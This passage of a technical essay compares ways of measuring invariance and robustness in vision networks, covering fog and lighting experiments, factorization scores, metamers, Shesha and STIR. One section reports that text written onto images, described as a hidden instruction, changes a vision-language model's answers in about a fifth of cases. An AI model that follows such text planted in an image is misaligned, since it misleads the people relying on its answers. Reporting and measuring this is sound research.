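3. **Train several copies.** When Chowdhury and colleagues trained PointNet++ with a loss weight of 0.5, one run reached 68 percent accuracy on undamaged objects and a repeat reached 82 percent. Ten runs per design, as in the fog experiments, give a reasonable estimate of the spread.
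4. **Score each factor separately.** For every level of fog, luminance and contrast, one should report both the IoU with the correct labels and the normalized layer distance. An average over factors could hide a case like RIConv++, which handles rotation well and noise badly.
5. **Test transfer.** One can add fog only to training scenes without buses and then test the network on buses in fog. A good result would favor invariance over specialization.
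6. **Silence units.** One can rank a layer's units by their invariance coefficient for fog and set the most invariant tenth to zero. The comparison is a group of less invariant units whose removal costs the same IoU in *clear* weather. If invariance matters, removing the invariant units should cost more in fog.

Before measuring, researchers should decide which result would count against the explanation. Suppose the normalized network still scores 0.08 higher in dense fog after the two networks are matched on clear images, but its layer distances are no smaller than the standard network's. Then smaller overall movement can't explain the gain. Invariance could explain it only if the representation moves less in the directions that the readout uses. Measuring how much the margins shrink in fog would test that.

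A second test is to train the standard network with an invariance loss strong enough to reduce its layer distances to those of the normalized network. If its IoU in fog is no higher than that of a control network trained on the same foggy images without the loss, smaller distances alone aren't enough to produce the gain.

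## Where invariance and robustness come apart

Suppose a layer has two units and the readout classifies each image as "road" or "car". The weights for "road" minus the weights for "car" are (4, 0), so only the first activation affects the classification. A street photograph has the representation (0.5, 0), which gives "road" a margin of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Dim light shifts this representation by (0, 3) in network A and by (−0.6, 0) in network B.

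| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved | 3 | 0.6 |
| New representation | (0.5, 3) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Margin of "road" over "car" | 2 | −0.4 |
| Prediction | road | car |

Network A's representation moves five times as far as network B's, but only B's prediction changes. A score based on distance would still rank B as more invariant.

Cosine similarity ranks the two networks correctly here, at 0.16 for A and −1 for B, but only by luck. If we add a third unit that always outputs 10 and that the readout does not use, the similarities become 0.96 for A and 0.998 for B, which reverses the ranking.

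### Keeping lighting separate from content

Network A still encodes the light, but in a direction that the readout doesn't use. This is *factorization*, in which a representation encodes an environmental factor in separate directions from content. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2024) introduces two scores that distinguish factorization from invariance.

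They placed objects on natural backgrounds to make 100 scenes. For each scene they made ten variants of the lighting, ten of the background, ten of the camera viewpoint and ten of the object's pose, or 4,000 images in all. The lighting variants have random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The scores for lighting take four steps:

1. Compute the variance of the layer's activations across the ten lighting variants of a scene, add it up over all units, and average over the scenes. Call the result V.
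2. Compute the total variance over all images, V_all. The invariance score is 1 − V/V_all.
3. Average each scene's activations over its lighting variants, which removes most of the effect of lighting. Find the directions that account for 90 percent of the remaining variance between scenes.
4. Compute V_in, the part of V that lies in those directions. The factorization score is 1 − V_in/V.

Suppose in the two-unit example, content varies only along the first activation, with a variance of 1. If lighting adds a variance of 9 along the second activation, invariance is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1 and factorization is 1. If lighting instead adds a variance of 0.36 along the first activation, invariance is 1 − 0.36/1.36 = 0.74 and factorization is 0. The representation is far more invariant in the second case, but lighting and content both change the same activation, so their effects can't be told apart.

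Lindsey and Issa tested whether this difference matters using recordings from two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V4 and IT. The monkeys had seen 64 objects in various poses and on various backgrounds, so the responses to each object form a cloud of points. Lindsey and Issa moved the centers of the clouds so that the objects differed along the same directions in which the clouds were already most spread out. The variance within and between clouds stayed the same, and so did the invariance, but a classifier identified the objects much less accurately in both areas.

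The experiment holds invariance fixed while performance falls, which few other studies do. It is an extreme case because the rotation produces about as much overlap as possible, and it concerns pose and background, not lighting.

Lindsey and Issa's evidence about artificial networks is only correlational. They compared many networks on how well they predicted brain activity and object recognition in monkeys and people, using 12 datasets. Networks that factorized lighting, background, viewpoint or pose more strongly tended to predict better. Networks that were more invariant to lighting or background also tended to predict better, but those more invariant to viewpoint or pose did not. These comparisons don't measure robustness, because a network can resemble a monkey's visual system and still fail in dim light.

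Someone who favors invariance can point out that lighting is one of the two factors for which invariance did well. Invariance and factorization also overlap. In the monkey recordings, invariance was higher when Lindsey and Issa measured it only within the directions that encode an object's identity. One can therefore describe factorization as invariance in those directions, and say that a distance over the whole layer includes too many others.

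But the factorization score doesn't show which directions affect a particular readout. Suppose the readout difference in the example were (4, −1) instead of (4, 0). Lighting would still change only the second activation, so factorization would still be 1, but the shift of (0, 3) would lower the margin from 2 to −1 and change the prediction to "car".

### Is factorization better than invariance?

Factorization could help a network handle combinations absent from its training data, such as a bus in fog. If fog adds the same vector to every representation, and this vector is perpendicular to the differences between objects, a linear readout that recognizes buses in clear weather will also recognize them in fog.

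*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear readouts that identify every factor in an image, such as the object and the weather, after training on only some of the combinations. The paper proves that if these readouts are correct on all other combinations, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from, then each representation must be a sum of one vector per factor. Changing one factor must also shift the representation in a direction perpendicular to the shift from changing any other factor. The proof covers factors with two values and a standard training method.

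Real networks meet this condition only partly. Uselis and colleagues examined three families of pretrained networks (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO). Sums of this kind explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the directions the networks' readouts used, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Networks that came closer to meeting this condition were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

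However, the theorem assumes that we want to read out the weather as well as the object. A network that only has to classify the object can discard the weather and so be invariant to it. The theorem shows what a network needs for both to be read out, but it doesn't show that factorization makes object recognition more robust than invariance does.

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison through a training experiment. The experiment used about 100,000 views of computer-generated houses, each rendered under ten lighting conditions. The usual training method pulls the representations of nearby views together regardless of lighting. The experiment added a second objective that pulls together images with the same lighting, and gave it one eighth of the network's final output. The researchers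 then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on it.

| Test | Lighting kept separate (%) | Usual training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 21.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects in low light | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| Type of lighting in low-light photographs | 52.8 | 50.1 |

The gain on ImageNet is small but larger than the standard errors, which are 0.4 and 0.1 points. The test on objects in low light is the closest to a robustness test, and the two networks perform practically equally on it. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rendered lighting with simple edits to brightness, contrast and color, the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Reserving half of the output for lighting lowered ImageNet accuracy to 19.4 percent. A network can evidently keep some information about lighting without harm, but the experiment doesn't show that this makes it more robust.

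### The same answer from a different internal state

Internal representations in vision-language models can also move a lot without changing the output. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, mainly using Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, and multiple-choice questions about roughly 14,000 images. They shifted, cropped, scaled or rotated each image, or wrote text on it naming a different answer from the one the model had chosen.

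For each change, they measured how often the model's answer changed and how far its internal state drifted. The internal state is the average last-layer representation of the words in the answer, and drift is how far that state moved, as a percentage of the average cosine distance between unrelated images.

| Change to the image | Drift (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4.1 | 6.2 |
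| Pad or crop | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Scale | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| Scale and pad | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Rotate | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| Text naming another answer | 77.7 | 19.2 |

When text was added, the state moved on average more than three quarters as far as it would for an unrelated image, yet the model kept its answer about 81 percent of the time. The cases in which the answer changed can't alone account for this average. If the state had moved only in those cases, it would have had to move four times the distance between unrelated images.

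Some of this drift may come from wording, because the model wrote its answers freely and could choose the same option in different words. Wani and colleagues therefore also measured the state just before the model began to answer. For open questions, its cosine similarity to the original state was 0.87 with added text and 0.99 after a shift, so the added text changed the state before the model wrote anything.

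The table also contains the best argument for invariance, which is that ranking the changes by drift gives the same order as ranking them by the share of answers that changed. A drift score would have correctly predicted which changes affect the most answers, but not how large the differences are. Drift is almost nine times as large for text as for rotation, while the share of changed answers is only 1.6 times as large.

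Text is also an odd test of invariance. A model that answers questions about images needs to read signs and labels, so its internal state *should* change when words appear. Wani and colleagues found that the meaning of the text mattered, since random letters changed only 6.4 percent of answers and empty boxes only 4.3 percent. They regard the misleading text as a hidden instruction to the model, unlike fog or dim light.

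Answers can also change without much loss of accuracy. Among 27,944 shifted images, 694 correct answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became correct, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points even though 6.2 percent of the answers changed. The model was therefore quite robust to shifts, although neither its state nor its answers were fully stable. Rotation lowered accuracy more, by 1.8 points.

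Larger models were more accurate but not more stable. Accuracy rose from 61.7 percent in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 65.4 percent in the 4-billion-parameter version, but the share of answers changed by misleading text also rose, from 19 to 27 percent. Gemma-3 showed the same pattern between its 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions. Its internal state also drifted more in the larger version, which again fits the view that drift and changed answers occur together.

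### Agreement between halves of a layer

A representation can also be stable in a sense that has little to do with the environment. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, introduced a score called Shesha, which measures whether different units of a layer arrange the same images in the same way:

1. Divide the layer's units at random into two halves.
2. In each half, compute the cosine distance between every pair of images.
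3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.
4. Repeat with 30 random divisions and average the results.

A score near 1 means that the similarities between images are nearly the same whichever half of the units is used to compute them. This is useful for anyone who plans to analyze only some of the units. But the calculation uses a single set of images and never compares an image with a changed version of itself. If every unit in a layer tracked image brightness in a slightly different way, the layer could score high despite being very sensitive to lighting.

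The Shesha score also depends on how the layer distributes information among its units. When Raju rotated one representation so that each new coordinate followed one of its main directions of variation, the score fell from 0.90 to almost zero. A rotation doesn't change the distance between any two points, so the normalized layer distance between clear and foggy images would stay the same. If we rotate the weights of a linear readout to match, every prediction stays the same too. Two networks can therefore be equally invariant and equally robust but have very different Shesha scores.

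Raju tested whether the Shesha score nevertheless predicts robustness in 170 pretrained vision networks, using images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. He compared each network's score on clean images with its loss of performance under 19 kinds of severe image damage, after correcting for performance on clean images. If more stable networks were more robust, they would lose less and the correlation would be negative. It was close to zero on CIFAR-100 (−0.03) and positive on CIFAR-10 (+0.26), where more stable networks lost slightly more. Raju concludes that there is no consistent association between stability and robustness.

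Shesha doesn't measure invariance, so this isn't evidence against it. Raju's performance measure, LogME, is also limited. It estimates how well a linear classifier could predict the labels from a representation. Computed on damaged images, it shows whether the information is still there, but not whether a deployed network's existing readout can use it. If damage shifted all representations by the same vector, LogME might hardly change, but the existing readout could fail on every image.

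Shesha does predict something narrower, which is how much accuracy varies among classifiers trained on random halves of each layer. On five of six datasets, Raju found less variation for networks with higher scores, after correcting for LogME. The DINOv2 family of networks shows that the score has little to do with general quality, since on CIFAR-10 it ranked second of 36 families by LogME and last by Shesha.

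### Invariance to changes that matter

Fog doesn't change the correct label of a street scene, so invariance to fog is desirable. But networks can also be invariant to changes that do alter the correct label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an image to which the network responds exactly as it does to another image that a person would put in a different category.

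To find such images, they built a classifier that can run backward. Its last layer has as many numbers as the input image, but only 1,000 of them, one per ImageNet category, determine the prediction. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the rest from a second, then ran the network backward to get a new image. The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gave the first photograph.

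This network was competitive for its time, with an ImageNet error of 29.5 percent, between VGG-19 at 28.7 percent and ResNet-18 at 30.4 percent. A search for similar images also succeeded with ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier that can't run backward, though the match was only approximate.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which only requires a network to predict the label. A network can often do this from a few reliable clues, without using the rest of the evidence. They propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and training the network to make this classifier fail. The information about the category then has to move into the numbers that determine the prediction.

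Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained to withstand any small change in pixel values were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than ordinary networks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, confirm this trade-off. They also made small changes that changed the category human judges assigned to an image, though the network's prediction provably couldn't change.

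The problem is the set of changes, not invariance itself. "Any small change in pixel values" includes some changes that alter the content, such as removing the few pixels that distinguish an 8 from a 3. Environmental factors exclude such changes by definition, but a badly chosen range can still include them. For example, an invariance loss that covers fog thick enough to hide a pedestrian also pushes the network to ignore the pedestrian in clear weather.

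### Images that a network can't tell apart

Jacobsen and colleagues needed a special network to construct their images, but *model metamers*, which serve a similar purpose, can be made with ordinary networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes them by starting with random noise and adjusting its pixels until the activations in a chosen layer nearly match those for a photograph. If no connections bypass that layer, all later layers and the prediction match as well.

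About 20 people per experiment viewed such images and assigned each to one of 16 categories. For all ten standard networks tested, people recognized the images less often as the matched layer got deeper, and were close to chance at the last layers. Many of the images looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on stylized images to rely less on texture.

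Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, made the metamers easier to recognize. But a network's robustness didn't explain how recognizable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks the two were correlated at 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks were higher on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust to adversarial changes, but one had much more recognizable metamers than the other.

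One can object that no camera would ever produce most of these images. A network could have thousands of metamers that people can't recognize and still label every real street scene correctly in fog. Metamers show that a network's invariances differ from ours, but they don't show that the difference will cause errors on the road.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Metamers match a photograph as closely as possible in one layer. Researchers can also look for images that differ as much as possible while a response stays the same. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for sets of images that all strongly activate one unit but differ from one another. In an early layer of VGG-19, they could at least double the smallest difference between any two images in a set while keeping the average activation above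 90 percent of its maximum. Some units responded to a texture wherever it appeared in their field of view, while others tolerated changes in color and small deformations.

Tausani and colleagues applied a search method called Stretch-and-Squeeze to the output units of a ResNet-50. It maximizes ("stretches") the distance from a reference image while minimizing ("squeezing") the change in a unit's activation. Researchers can choose the layer where they measure this distance. An image generator produces candidates, and an evolutionary algorithm favors those that no other candidate beats on both measures.

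| Layer stretched | What mainly changed in the images |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Luminance and contrast |
| A middle layer | Texture and color |
| A deep layer | Pose, viewpoint or number of objects |

The invariances we find in a unit therefore depend on the space in which we measure the difference between images. A unit that tolerates large changes in brightness may also tolerate changes in texture, but a search based on pixels would rarely find the texture changes.

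The method can also run in reverse, searching for the smallest change to an image that silences a unit. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, changes with an average Euclidean distance of 72 in pixel values eliminated the response. The images from the search for invariance were 271 away but lowered the response by only 34 percent. As in the two-unit example, a change almost four times as large had much less effect because it went in a different direction.

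Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 categories. Overall, people recognized images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the standard one. But as the stretched layer got deeper, recognition got worse for the adversarially trained network and better for the standard one. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's tolerance of pixel changes closer to ours, but not its tolerance of changes in deeper layers. However, these images lie near the limits of what a unit tolerates, so they are weak evidence about typical photographs.

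### Do two networks ignore the same things?

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, use one network as the standard for another. Their score, *similarity through inverted representations* (STIR), takes two steps:

1. For each photograph, start from random pixels and adjust them until the first network's representation nearly matches that of the photograph.
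2. Give the photographs and the constructed images to the second network, and compute CKA between its two sets of representations.

A score near 1 means that the second network also responds to each constructed image much as it does to the photograph. The score can change if the two networks are swapped. Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights.

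| Pair of networks | CKA on photographs | STIR, in each direction | Same prediction for constructed images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 | 52 and 35 |
| Adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 | 89 and 90 |

STIR shows that the two standard networks ignore different changes, even though their representations of ordinary photographs are almost identical by CKA. Networks can also be equally robust without having the same invariances. Three methods of adversarial training produced networks with similar accuracy on clean and attacked images, yet STIR between them was often only around 0.5. STIR also has the weaknesses of CKA, so it would miss a shift that affects all images alike.

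Nanda and colleagues call high invariance of the representation "a necessary (though not sufficient) condition" for robustness. The metamers and the constructed ImageNet pictures support the claim that it is not sufficient. Network A is a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary, unless invariance means only invariance along the directions that affect the prediction.

### Which score would reveal each failure

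| Failure | Score that misses it | Score that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A small shift changes the prediction (network B) | Normalized layer distance, which is low | Change in the margin |
| A large shift looks harmful but isn't (network A) | Normalized layer distance, which is high | Factorization, checked against the change in the margin |
| The answer stays the same while the internal state drifts | Agreement between answers | Distance divided by the distance between unrelated images, together with the margin |
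| Halves of a layer agree, but performance drops on damaged images | Shesha | Performance on damaged images with the existing readout; layer distance between clean and damaged versions can help locate the cause |
| The content changes but the response doesn't | Any invariance score, and selectivity measured on ordinary photographs | Metamers or Stretch-and-Squeeze, with people labeling the images |
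| Two similar networks ignore different changes | CKA on ordinary photographs | STIR |

Excessive invariance is the hardest of these failures to detect. The classifier that Jacobsen and colleagues built separated ordinary photographs about as well as competing classifiers did, so dividing by the distance between photographs wouldn't have exposed the problem. Detecting it requires images designed to reveal it and someone to judge what they show.

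The change in the margin is much easier to measure and needs no labels. For a linear readout, it is the product (w_i − w_j) · δ from the margin argument, which is 0 for network A and −2.4 for network B. For a readout with several layers, one can replace w_i − w_j with the gradient of the margin with respect to the activations. This approximation gets worse as the shift grows, so for dense fog, comparing the margins directly at the output, pixel by pixel, is safer.
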